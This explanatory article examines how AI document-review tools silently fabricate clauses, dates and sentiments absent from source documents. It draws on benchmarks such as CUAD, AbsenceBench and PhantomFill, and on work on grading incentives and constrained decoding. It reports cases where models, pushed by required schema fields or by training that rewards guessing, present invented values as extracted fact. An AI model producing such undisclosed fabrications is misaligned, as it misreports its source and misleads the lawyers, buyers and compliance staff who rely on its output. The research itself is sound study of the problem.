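# Silent Fabrication by AI Document-Review Tools

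## What document-review tools do and what silent fabrication is

A document-review tool is software that uses a language model to find and report chosen facts or clauses in documents. According to Murdoch's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, solicitors use such tools to review commercial agreements, investigate a company before a purchase and prepare for a possible claim. Thomson Reuters, which sells a tool called CoCounsel, says such tools extract clauses, key terms, obligations, deadlines, parties and risks, among other things. The result is often a table with an entry for each fact the user asked about.

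Silent fabrication occurs when the tool lists a clause, date or amount in that table as found in a document that does not contain it, and nothing in the output marks the entry as different from the others.

In this example, a services agreement between a supplier and a customer sets an annual fee of $240,000 and a two-year term from 1 March 2026, and gives Delaware addresses for formal notices. It has no clauses that limit either party's liability, choose a governing law or cover renewal. A user asks for six facts.

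| Field | Honest tool | Fabricating tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual fee | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Start date | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Length of term | Two years | Two years |
| Cap on liability | Not in the document | Twelve months' fees ($240,000) |
| Governing law | Not in the document | Delaware |
| Renewal | Not in the document | Automatic, for one-year periods |

Every entry in the right-hand column is the sort of thing a services agreement contains. Only half of them are in this one.

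### From file to table

Contracts arrive as Word files or PDFs, and a converter has to turn them into text before a language model can work on them. The model never receives anything the converter drops. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, discovered that their own converter had been losing headers, footers, footnotes and tracked changes. No error had alerted them, and they found the gap only when they ran an outside benchmark. Some tools have no converter of their own and leave the model's provider to turn the pages into something the model can process. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExtractBench*, a test of extraction from PDFs, by sending each file straight to the provider.

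The tool next selects the text to give the model. The credit agreements in *ExtractBench* are 100 to 250 pages long. A tool can pass the whole text to the model, or cut it into chunks and pick a few for each field. *Contract2Plan* (2026), a design for planning purchases and stock from contract terms, searches by both exact wording and meaning, so a query for "minimum purchase" also finds "MOQ" (minimum order quantity). It then ranks the results and keeps the best few passages per field. A clause that ranks too low never reaches the model, and a careless cut can separate a clause from the heading that limits it to certain dates, regions or products. Han and Jalagam (2025), who built a contract pipeline at the company Box, write in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* that its performance depends most on text conversion, chunk selection, and how one prompts the model and structures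 its answer.

The model then receives the passages, an instruction and a schema. The schema is a fixed list of fields and the type of answer each accepts, such as a number for the fee or a date for the start. A closed-list field accepts only one of a fixed set of values, such as "automatic" or "by agreement" for renewal. Schemas vary widely in size. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a comparison of models on contract extraction, uses 26 fields, while Ferguson and colleagues use 13 for credit agreements and 369 for the financial reports that US companies file.

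The model uses all this to generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the instruction, the passages, the schema and the answer so far. When it reaches the annual fee, the passage makes "$240,000" far more probable than anything else, so the model produces the right figure. But this process doesn't copy the figure from the contract or check that it is there. When the model reaches governing law and the passages contain no such clause, the same calculation still produces an answer, which may be "not in the document" or "Delaware".

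Older tools could not make this mistake. In *CUAD* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues trained models to mark the start and end of a relevant passage in a contract, or to return an empty span if there was none. When the best model was set to find 80 percent of the relevant clauses, more than half of the passages it highlighted were irrelevant. But each highlight was real contract text, and a lawyer who looked at it could see that, say, a warranty clause was not a liability cap. A model that generates its answer can produce text that is not in the contract. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey of methods for pulling structured facts out of text, says that generative methods avoid the errors that build up between separate processing steps but often output items that do not exist in the source.

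Finally, ordinary software takes the model's output, typically in JSON (a text format that pairs each field name with a value), and writes the values to a table or contract database or passes them to another program. In *Contract2Plan*, they go to a program that calculates what to order. Each cell holds only the value unless the designer also stores the source passage with it.

### Four outcomes for a field

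A document either contains the information for a field or doesn't, and the tool either reports a value or reports that the information is missing, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Tool reports a value | Tool reports absence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document contains it | Correct finding | Omission |
| Document lacks it | Fabrication | Correct absence |

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, an audit of contract extraction, count these outcomes and compute two error rates from them:

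- False-acceptance rate (FAR) = fabrications ÷ (fabrications + correct absences)
- False-rejection rate (FRR) = omissions ÷ (omissions + correct findings)

FAR is the share of absent clauses that the tool reports as present, and FRR is the share of present clauses that it reports as absent. In the running example, the fabricating tool has an FAR of 3/3 and an FRR of 0/3. A tool that answered "not in the document" to all six questions would have an FAR of 0/3 and an FRR of 3/3. Both tools get three of the six fields right, so accuracy alone would rank them equal.

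The grid leaves out errors in which a tool locates the right clause but misreports its content. For example, it can find the fee clause and still return the wrong figure, $420,000. Ferguson and colleagues class this separately, as an accuracy error, and Yadav and Gurugubelli judge the content of each correctly detected clause in a further step. Such an error can do as much damage as an invention, but a reader who checks the fee clause will find the true figure. To check an invented cap, the reader must read the whole contract to establish that there is none.

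Blank cells can also be ambiguous. *ExtractBench* distinguishes a field that the model explicitly sets to null (an empty value) from a field that is missing from the output. An explicit null indicates that the value is absent, while a missing field could simply mean that the output broke off early. Many tables would show both as the same empty box.

Inferences are harder to classify. An inference is a value that the document does not state and that the tool works out from other text or from general knowledge. The services agreement gives no end date, for example, but two years from 1 March 2026 run to 29 February 2028, and a tool that returns this date with the calculation is useful. "Delaware law, judging by the notice addresses" is also an inference, but a poor one, because an address for letters does not determine which law applies. If the tool shows its basis for each value, the reader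 can accept the date and reject the governing law. If it presents both as text found in the contract, both are silent fabrications, even though the date is right, because a reader who sees only the table cannot tell which inference is sound.

Models also do this outside contracts. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), a study of extraction from chemistry texts, found that models frequently reported implicit information that the human annotators had deliberately left out. It attributes this to the models' use of prior knowledge about how such experiments usually go.

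A fabrication is "silent" when nothing in the output shows that the tool made it up. A caveat, a low-confidence flag or the words "not stated, assumed" would show this, provided the field has room for them. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls and a form that required the customer's sentiment and a representative quote. The quote field accepted free text, and the model wrote that no quote was available. The sentiment field accepted only values from a list that had no option for missing evidence, and in all 20 trials the model silently fabricated a sentiment, such as "frustrated".

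In the services agreement example, the invented cap appears in the same column and format as the fee, so it looks as if it also came from the contract. A quick check can even appear to confirm it, because searching the contract for "$240,000" or "Delaware" will get a hit.

### The CUAD contracts

Counting fabrications requires documents for which someone has already established what is absent. Most measurements on contracts use CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues built with The Atticus Project, a non-profit of legal experts. It contains 510 commercial contracts of 25 types, with 13,101 labelled clauses in 41 categories. The contracts come from EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

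Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, following more than 100 pages of rules, and experienced lawyers reviewed their work. To find clauses the reviewers had missed, the team ran eBrevia, a commercial review tool, over the contracts and examined every clause that only the software had flagged. They added the genuine ones and repeated the process until practically all of the remaining flags were wrong. An unlabelled category in CUAD is therefore decent evidence, though not proof, that the contract lacks the clause.

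All three of the clauses missing from the services agreement correspond to CUAD categories, and the definitions are worth knowing because they are not always the obvious ones:

- "Cap on Liability" covers a maximum amount for recovery and also a time limit for bringing claims.
- "Governing Law" asks which state's or country's law governs the interpretation of the contract.
- "Renewal Term" asks what follows the initial term, and includes both automatic extensions and extensions that one party can trigger by notice.

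The clause a reviewer asks about is usually absent from the contract. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) put CUAD's test questions to 19 language models and instructed them to answer "no related clause" when the contract had none. That was the correct answer for 70 percent of the 4,128 pairs of contract and question. A tool that tends to fill every cell therefore has many opportunities to make errors. When Yadav and Gurugubelli ran four models over all 510 CUAD contracts, the models reported between 8 and 19 percent of the absent clauses as present.

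*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for legal language models, considered including CUAD but left it out, partly because its labels were inconsistent. For the parties to a contract, annotators had sometimes marked a short company name and sometimes a long phrase. This problem mostly concerns where a labelled passage begins and ends, so it bears less on whether a clause exists at all. The choice of contracts is a larger concern for anyone applying CUAD results elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that EDGAR contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general, so error rates on CUAD may not carry over to a short services agreement.

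### Who relies on the tables

AI document-review tools are probably used most heavily in due diligence, the investigation that a buyer or investor makes before a deal. A commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, estimates that a mid-sized acquisition involves 1,500 or more documents, and says AI tools can review them in hours instead of weeks. It also describes a hypothetical failure in which a tool flags 47 change-of-control clauses, which give the other party rights if the company changes hands. Three of the clauses do not exist, because the model assembled them from language in neighbouring contracts, and the tool also misses two real ones.

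An invented consent right would waste a buyer's time and weaken its bargaining position. The buyer's lawyers would write to a customer of the target company to request permission that the contract does not require, and the customer, now aware that the buyer thinks it needs permission, could ask for a concession in return.

An invented cap is worse because it gives nobody a reason to write to anyone. Suppose the supplier in the running example causes its customer a loss of $2 million. The supplier's managers, relying on the table, believe their exposure ends at $240,000, but the contract sets no limit. They may have bought too little insurance because of that belief. Yadav and Gurugubelli call this a false risk ceiling and note that people may rely on it for months. The same mistake would lead someone acquiring the supplier to underestimate what the company might owe. Bloomberg Government's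 *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that unchecked AI output can lead to claims for fraud or breach of representations after closing. These warnings from lawyers and researchers use hypothetical examples, and none documents an actual loss from an invented clause.

Compliance and procurement staff also depend on extracted terms. A compliance officer needs to know which duties apply and by when, and a purchasing system needs the minimum order and the price tiers. The documents often lack these terms. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), small models found nearly all of the values that the regulatory documents contained, but more than half of the values they returned were wrong. The study attributes this to the models producing plausible values where the documents had none. If a purchasing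 system uses a made-up minimum order quantity in its calculations, the company buys stock that no contract required it to take.

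## Why language models miss absent text and what they write in its place

When a tool reports Delaware law for a contract that has no governing-law clause, the underlying model has missed that the clause is absent and written a substitute. Researchers have mostly studied these two failures separately. They delete lines from text to measure how well models detect the gap, and hide contract clauses to measure how well models guess what belongs there. Neither kind of test explains why a model answers at all when its evidence is weak. The best-known explanation is that this results from how developers grade models.

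### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models an original document and a copy from which they had deleted about a tenth of the lines. The model had to list exactly the deleted lines. The 4,302 test items come from three domains:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.
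- Computer-generated sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order.
- Pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 20 busy projects on GitHub. The prompt asks which changed lines a developer lost while editing the project's history.

The original and the copy together average about 5,000 tokens, which is short for a current model. A simple program could solve every item by comparing the two texts line by line.

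Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). Recall (R) is the share of the deleted lines that the model listed, and precision (P) is the share of the listed lines that had been deleted. Recall alone would not work, because a model could score 100 percent by copying out the whole original.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning scored highest of the 14 models, averaging 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code, where no model scored above 40. Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, averaged 14.7 percent, although it gets a perfect score at this length on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one odd sentence in a long text.

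To compare how well models find deletions and additions, the team gave three of the models copies with extra lines and asked them to identify the additions. They also tried marking each deletion with the words "missing line". The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model and domain | Lines deleted | Deleted and marked | Lines inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
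| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, code | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, code | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

On average, F1 was 56.9 points lower for deletions than for insertions. That gap probably overstates how much harder it is to detect missing text than added text. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the prompt stated this. Such lines stand out in a poem, and even more in code. Extra lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison.

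Fewer deletions made the task harder. Fu and colleagues suggest that when several neighbouring lines are missing, a model can reproduce them in one run, whereas scattered single deletions keep interrupting it. Extended reasoning raised F1 by an average of only 7.9 percent in the two models that the team ran both with and without it. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the original and the copy combined. The team suspects that the models were rebuilding the document in their reasoning, a method that would probably fail for anything subtler than a verbatim deletion.

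### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, the operation by which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) combines information from different parts of its input. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value.
2. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, and gets a score for each pair. A close match gets a high score.
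3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight on token *i* is exp(q·kᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(q·kⱼ) over all the available tokens *j*.
4. It adds up the values of those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no keys and can't receive attention weight. The weights must add up to 1, so all the weight goes to text that is still there. An inserted line has keys that later tokens can match directly. To find a deletion, the model has to search the copy for a counterpart to each line of the original and somehow detect that nothing matched well.

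Fu and colleagues tested this idea with marked copies, in which a marker gives the missing line a position and a key. They tried two markers, the words "missing line" and a row of ten underscores. Across both markers and all three models, F1 rose by an average of 35.7 percent relative to its unmarked level. The words worked better than the underscores.

This fits what the team calls its initial hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. A marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader, including a human. The experiment compared inputs with outputs and did not examine the models' attention weights. Attention also doesn't make deletions undetectable, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4 on number sequences without markers or extended reasoning. Even with markers, it scored only 64.9 on code, so something besides the missing key was lowering its score.

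These models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to a tool sold in late 2026. More recently, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a related task, checking AI-written clinical notes for errors. It gives the same explanation, that a checker can quote a false statement but has nothing to quote when it objects to an omission. A panel re-examined suspected errors and upheld 32.2 percent of the wrong doses, 24.6 percent of the fabrications and 6.1 percent of the omissions. Some of this gap may arise because whether a note should have mentioned something is often a matter of opinion, while a dose is right or wrong.

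The clinical study also notes that markers can't help a checker, because anyone able to place them would already know what was missing. An automated search for a better prompt found another way around the problem, which was to have the model work through a list and check whether each item is present, instead of asking it one open question about what is missing.

### From poems to contracts

A contract reviewer usually has no original to compare with, except when checking a negotiated draft against the company's standard form, which is very nearly the *AbsenceBench* task. More commonly, a tool fills in a table of fields, and the schema serves the same purpose as the list in the clinical study. The schema specifies what might be missing, so the model only has to decide, for each field, whether any passage provides the information.

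That makes the job easier because the model doesn't have to discover that a contract can lack a governing-law clause. It also makes the job harder because the model has only a description of the clause to match against the text, where a model in *AbsenceBench* has the exact words, and lawyers can draft the same clause in many ways. If the attention hypothesis is right, a model searching for a governing-law clause in a contract without one should attend most to the most closely related text, which in the services agreement described earlier could well be the Delaware addresses for notices. This extrapolates from poems and code, and Fu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to legal documents, although they expect other settings to be harder.

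Models usually recognize that a clause is missing from a real contract when a field calls for that specific clause. All four models in Yadav and Gurugubelli's CUAD audit got more than 80 percent of the absent clauses right, which rules out the strongest version of the claim, that models cannot detect absence at all. Fabrication occurs among the absent clauses they get wrong.

Models do much worse when they aren't told what to look for. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to plant flaws in contracts from the CUAD and ContractNLI collections, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. One of the five types of flaw is omission, the removal of information that the contract needs to make sense or be enforceable. In the simplest task, a model was given the original and the altered contract and asked whether there were any discrepancies.

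For omissions planted in CUAD contracts, the four models answered correctly between 34 and 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.8 percent of the contracts in which an omission had left the text inconsistent, but its precision of 49.6 percent and accuracy of 49.8 percent imply that it also flagged about 95 percent of the unaltered contracts.

A second task was closer to a reviewer's position because the model saw only the altered contract. It had to classify the text as contradicting itself, contradicting the law or doing neither. On omissions from CUAD contracts, all four models scored between 50 and 52.3 percent.

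*Better Call CLAUSE* provides only limited evidence about how models handle absent text. On CUAD, the models did about as badly on ambiguous wording and inconsistent terms as on omissions, so the results show a general inability to spot planted flaws. On ContractNLI, every model had its lowest F1 on omissions that broke a legal requirement, but the published figures imply that this group also had the smallest share of altered contracts, which by itself lowers F1. The answer key also assumes that unaltered contracts have no discrepancies, though real contracts often have some. A model that flagged an unaltered contract may therefore have found a genuine drafting error and been marked wrong. The models tested were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o-mini.

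### Predicting a missing clause

A model that misses a gap still has to fill in the field, and contract text is unusually easy to guess. The clearest measurement of this comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), in which two law professors set out to help courts with contracts that don't address the event in dispute. A judge may then have to supply the missing term, and legal scholars have generally assumed that the rest of the contract gives little evidence of what that term would have been.

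To test the assumption, they took three contracts from US federal court files and hid one clause in each:

- In a talent agency's contract with a rapper, the hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency's own gross negligence was the reason.
- In an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, it made the client owe the full percentage fee if he settled without the firm's knowledge or consent.
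- In a drinks company's agreement to buy bottles, it let the manufacturer charge for stock that it had made in response to the buyer's forecasts.

Readers saw the contract with one clause hidden and the gap marked, along with a short account of a dispute that the clause would resolve. They chose the outcome from four options. Arbel and Hoffman gave six models the same test, 20 runs each, with two of the three contracts in every run. They then ran two variations. In one, they redrafted each contract to favour the other party. In the other, they gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute.

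| Who answered, and from what | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 25% |
| 465 members of the public, full contract | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges, full contract | 59% |
| Six models, full contract | 88% |
| Six models, redrafted contract | 60% |
| Six models, title only | 68% |

The last row matters most for document review. Models that had seen none of the contract's text were right more often than lawyers who had read all of it. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one-third from the particular contract. This roughly matches the accuracy gains, since the title alone raised accuracy to 43 points above chance and the full contract raised it to 63 points above chance, and 43/63 is 68 percent.

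Removing the text did not reduce accuracy for the fee agreement or the bottle contract, but accuracy fell almost to chance for the talent contract, which was apparently unlike most others of its kind.

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts from EDGAR, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. The six models averaged 87 percent accuracy. Memorised text cannot explain this, at least for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because 112 of the contracts were filed after both models' training had ended and their accuracy on those was no lower. The models did best on documents that follow a template, such as promissory notes (98 percent), securities and subscription agreements (96) and credit facilities (95). They did worst on indemnification provisions (61), registration rights (67) and employment agreements (76), whose terms parties tend to negotiate individually.

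All six models failed on the same five contracts. According to Arbel and Hoffman's model-assisted audit, the hidden clause in each one reversed the usual rule. For example, one licence let the licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. Over the whole set, accuracy was 93.6 percent where the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market rule and 59.8 percent where it went against it. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

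Multiple choice makes guessing easier than open-ended questions do. In a further test on 145 EDGAR agreements, the models had to write out the hidden provision, and another model graded their answers. Given only the description of the dispute, they reproduced the provision 53 percent of the time. Adding the contract raised this only to 61 percent.

One error in the bottle contract resembles a fabricated table entry. A follow-up question was about the price the manufacturer could charge for the unwanted bottles. The hidden clause allowed either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. All 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly got this one wrong, and 81 of them chose the fixed price in the contract's first section. Arbel and Hoffman think a conspicuous number elsewhere in the document drew the models away from the correct answer. An invented liability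 cap of $240,000 in the services agreement would arise in much the same way, because $240,000 is the annual fee.

### How far the experiment applies to fabrication

Arbel and Hoffman marked in the prompt where a clause was missing and asked the models to predict it. Their experiment therefore measures what models can supply, but not how often they supply it unasked.

The hidden clauses were also real terms that the parties had agreed on, and the rest of the contract was drafted to fit them, so traces remained. The talent contract, for example, still provided elsewhere that cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A clause that the parties never discussed leaves no such traces, and one that they discussed and rejected may leave misleading ones. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method reveals little about terms on which the parties disagreed.

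A prediction that is right most of the time can be useful to a court, because the judge knows that the term is missing and has to fill the gap. Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side submit a model's prediction as evidence and disclose the model, its version and the prompt, so that the other side can run its own test and argue about the result.

The reader of an extraction table instead wants to know what the contract contains. Suppose a tool predicts the governing law for 100 contracts that have no governing-law clause, and 88 of the predictions match what the parties would have chosen. All 100 entries are still false as reports of the contracts. The reader also can't discount them the way a judge could, because the table doesn't label them as predictions.

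Sometimes the most important fact about a clause is that it is missing. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, where parties give up claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than 20 times the fee for the job. If such waivers are common in contracts of that type, a model would have good statistical grounds to predict one, and a table that listed it would have concealed the company's largest risk.

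Prediction is also least reliable for unusual terms, which are often the reason for commissioning a review. A buyer's lawyers want to know about the one licence in 200 that lets the licensee sublicense freely. If the model never receives that clause, it will probably guess that the licence restricts sublicensing like the other 199.

### Why training favours an answer

A model could still write "not in the document" whenever its evidence is thin, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing both discourage this. A model first learns to produce text that resembles its training data. When the data doesn't let it tell a true statement from a false one, it will sometimes produce the false one, just as any classifier makes errors on cases it can't separate. Developers then tune models to do well on benchmarks, most of which give no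 credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty.

To see the size of the incentive, suppose that, given a model's evidence, there is a 30 percent chance that a contract has a governing-law clause naming Delaware, a 10 percent chance that the clause names another law, and a 60 percent chance that there is no such clause. The model can answer "Delaware" or "not in the document".

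| Grading rule | Expected score for "Delaware" | Expected score for "not in the document" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a correct value, 0 for anything else | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct value, −1 for a wrong value, 0 for declining | −0.40 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct value or a correct report of absence, 0 for anything else | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Under the first rule, "Delaware" is probably wrong but still has a higher expected score than not answering, as would any guess with a nonzero chance of being right. Under the second rule, not answering has the higher expected score. In general, if a wrong value loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers too, because adding a few hallucination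 tests would not outweigh the leaderboards that reward guessing.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar case and finds only a partial exception in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. WildBench scores answers on a 10-point scale, so it can give some credit for expressing uncertainty, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" would earn less than a fair answer with minor fabrications. The survey applies the same argument to the reward signals that developers use in training. If these favour long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will move the model towards detailed fabrication.

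The argument fits contract extraction less well than general knowledge quizzes, because contract benchmarks often use something like the third rule. In *ContractEval*, for example, "no related clause" is the correct answer to most questions, so a model that always guessed would do very badly. Grading can therefore explain invented clauses only if models learn to guess on other tests and carry that habit over to contracts. That is plausible, but testing it directly would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing how often each version invents a clause that a contract lacks.

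*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how users perceive unreliable answers, sets out two rival explanations. One concerns human feedback. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A user who asks "What is the cap on liability?" has implied that there is one, and a model trained this way may accept the premise. This effect could operate alongside the grading incentive, and the two would be hard to separate from outside.

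Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. This has little bearing on contracts, because the proof doesn't establish how often errors will occur on a services agreement, and a lawyer can confirm that the agreement has no liability cap by reading it.

Evidence that models often have the information they would need to decline counts against all of these accounts. The same paper cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they rate as 80 percent likely are right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration may be worse for questions about the contents of a particular document. But Usman's support-ticket experiment also suggests that models have this information, since GPT-5.5 reported the missing quote on the same forms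 where it invented a sentiment.

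## How required fields force an answer

On the support-ticket form described earlier, GPT-5.5 reported that it had no customer quote but invented the customer's sentiment. It had no evidence for either field, which suggests that the form caused the difference. Sometimes software blocks every honest answer while the model is writing, but in other cases the model invents an answer even though it could give an honest one.

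### How a schema reaches the model

The simplest method is to paste the schema, a list of fields and permitted answers, into the prompt with the contract text and ask for JSON that matches it. The model can still depart from the schema by skipping a field, writing "not stated" where a date belongs, or replying in prose.

Such departures can crash the program that reads the output, so model providers also offer constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that the schema permits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), it works like this:

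1. Before the model writes anything, the provider's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which outputs are valid.
2. At each step, the model computes its token probabilities as usual.
3. The software works out from the grammar and the output so far which tokens could come next in a valid output.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks the next token from the rest.

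OpenAI had also trained its new model to follow complicated schemas. On the company's own test, the model matched the schema 93 percent of the time without the constraint and 100 percent of the time with it, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent. These figures measure only whether the output matches the schema, and OpenAI warns that the values can still be wrong.

A model often gets the schema both as a description in its prompt and as a grammar that constrains its output. Anthropic uses both methods, according to its developer guide *Structured outputs*. OpenAI's *Prompt generation* describes a non-strict setting that uses the same schema-trained model without the constraint.

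### One closed-list field, token by token

Suppose the schema for the services agreement has one required field, "renewal", which accepts only "automatic" or "by agreement". The agreement has no renewal clause, and the model's probabilities strongly favour saying so. Constrained decoding closes off each way of doing that:

1. The output has to start with an opening brace. A sentence such as "The agreement does not mention renewal" starts with a letter, so the software blocks it.
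2. The model could close the brace at once and return an empty form. Because the field is required, the software blocks the closing brace until the field has a value.
3. After the field's name, the model could write null. Both permitted values are text, so only an opening quotation mark is valid.
4. Inside the quotation marks, the model could write "not stated". Only "automatic" and "by" can begin a permitted value, so the software blocks "not".
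5. After either of those words, the grammar fixes the rest of the output.

The model has a real choice only at the fourth step. The table gives made-up probabilities for that step and treats each word as one token. The last column shows what would happen if the list also included "not stated" as an escape value.

| Next token | Model's own probability | List without escape value | List with "not stated" |
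| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | 80% | 0% | 83% |
| "automatic" | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| "by" | 4% | 25% | 4% |
| Anything else | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The new probability of a permitted token is its original probability divided by the total for all permitted tokens. For "automatic" that is 12/(12 + 4), or 75 percent. An improbable answer thus becomes the most likely entry in the table. The division also hides how improbable it was. If the original figures had been 0.12 and 0.04 percent, "automatic" would still fill the field three times out of four.

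A number field is just as restrictive, because the grammar allows only a number there. But in a free-text field, it allows almost any characters between the quotation marks, including "no renewal clause found".

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the answer, so a model could correctly conclude in its reasoning that the agreement has no renewal clause and still have to pick "automatic" or "by agreement".

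### The PhantomFill experiment

The main evidence on how models respond to such forms comes from *PhantomFill*, a July 2026 paper by Usman, an independent researcher. Usman asked 13 models about material that could not contain the answer and varied only the required reply format.

The larger part of the experiment used 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting. Each post came with counts of likes and replies, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, in one of three formats:

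- Prose of two to four sentences, in which the model could simply explain that it had no replies to read.
- JSON with an escape value in every field. The closed-list fields accepted "insufficient evidence", and the others accepted null.
- JSON with required fields and no escape value. The model had to choose a sentiment from a list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

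The prompt included the schema, but constrained decoding was not used. A program scored the JSON answers by checking for concrete values, and another language model judged the prose answers. The figures below show the percentage of answers in which the model invented a reaction, and most come from 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
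| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40 times) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, in every trial when the fields were required, and in none when it had the escape value. In one case, for instance, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen. The nine open models, which anyone can download and run, have between 0.8 and 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). All nine invented a reaction every time the fields were required, and most ignored the escape value when it was available.

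Usman repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models with 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in every answer with required fields, but never in prose or when the form offered an escape value. On the required form, it invented the sentiment, a closed-list field, in all 20 trials, apparently from details such as a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented the free-text quote, but in 3 of the 20 trials it invented entries for a list of main complaints that had a minimum length.

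Usman concludes that models fabricate where no disclaimer fits, and puts lists with a minimum length in the same category as closed-list fields. The ticket results support this for closed lists but less clearly for lists with a minimum length, since GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints in 17 of 20 trials. A list of free-text items can include a disclaimer as an item.

The three Claude models never invented anything about the customer, in any format. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every required field correctly, so the Claude models were not refusing all such forms. With required fields, Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90 percent of trials in one test but never invented the customer's in the other. Usman suggests that models may learn in training to treat attributing invented words to one person as harmful and describing a crowd as ordinary summary,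 but also notes that the ticket form asked for a verbatim quote, which made the problem more obvious.

### Instructions and enforced schemas

Usman tested an instruction that told the models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when they had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where the models answered in prose, it cut fabrication from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, it had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model, all of which still fabricated every time. It worked completely on Phi-4, which wrote null in every field even though the schema did not allow it. Opus resisted fabricating with or without the instruction.

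Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so a result of 100 percent is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 percent. Even that would be far too high for a team relying on the instruction. The team could test its prompt in a chat window, see the model decline properly, and then lose the protection when it switched to a form.

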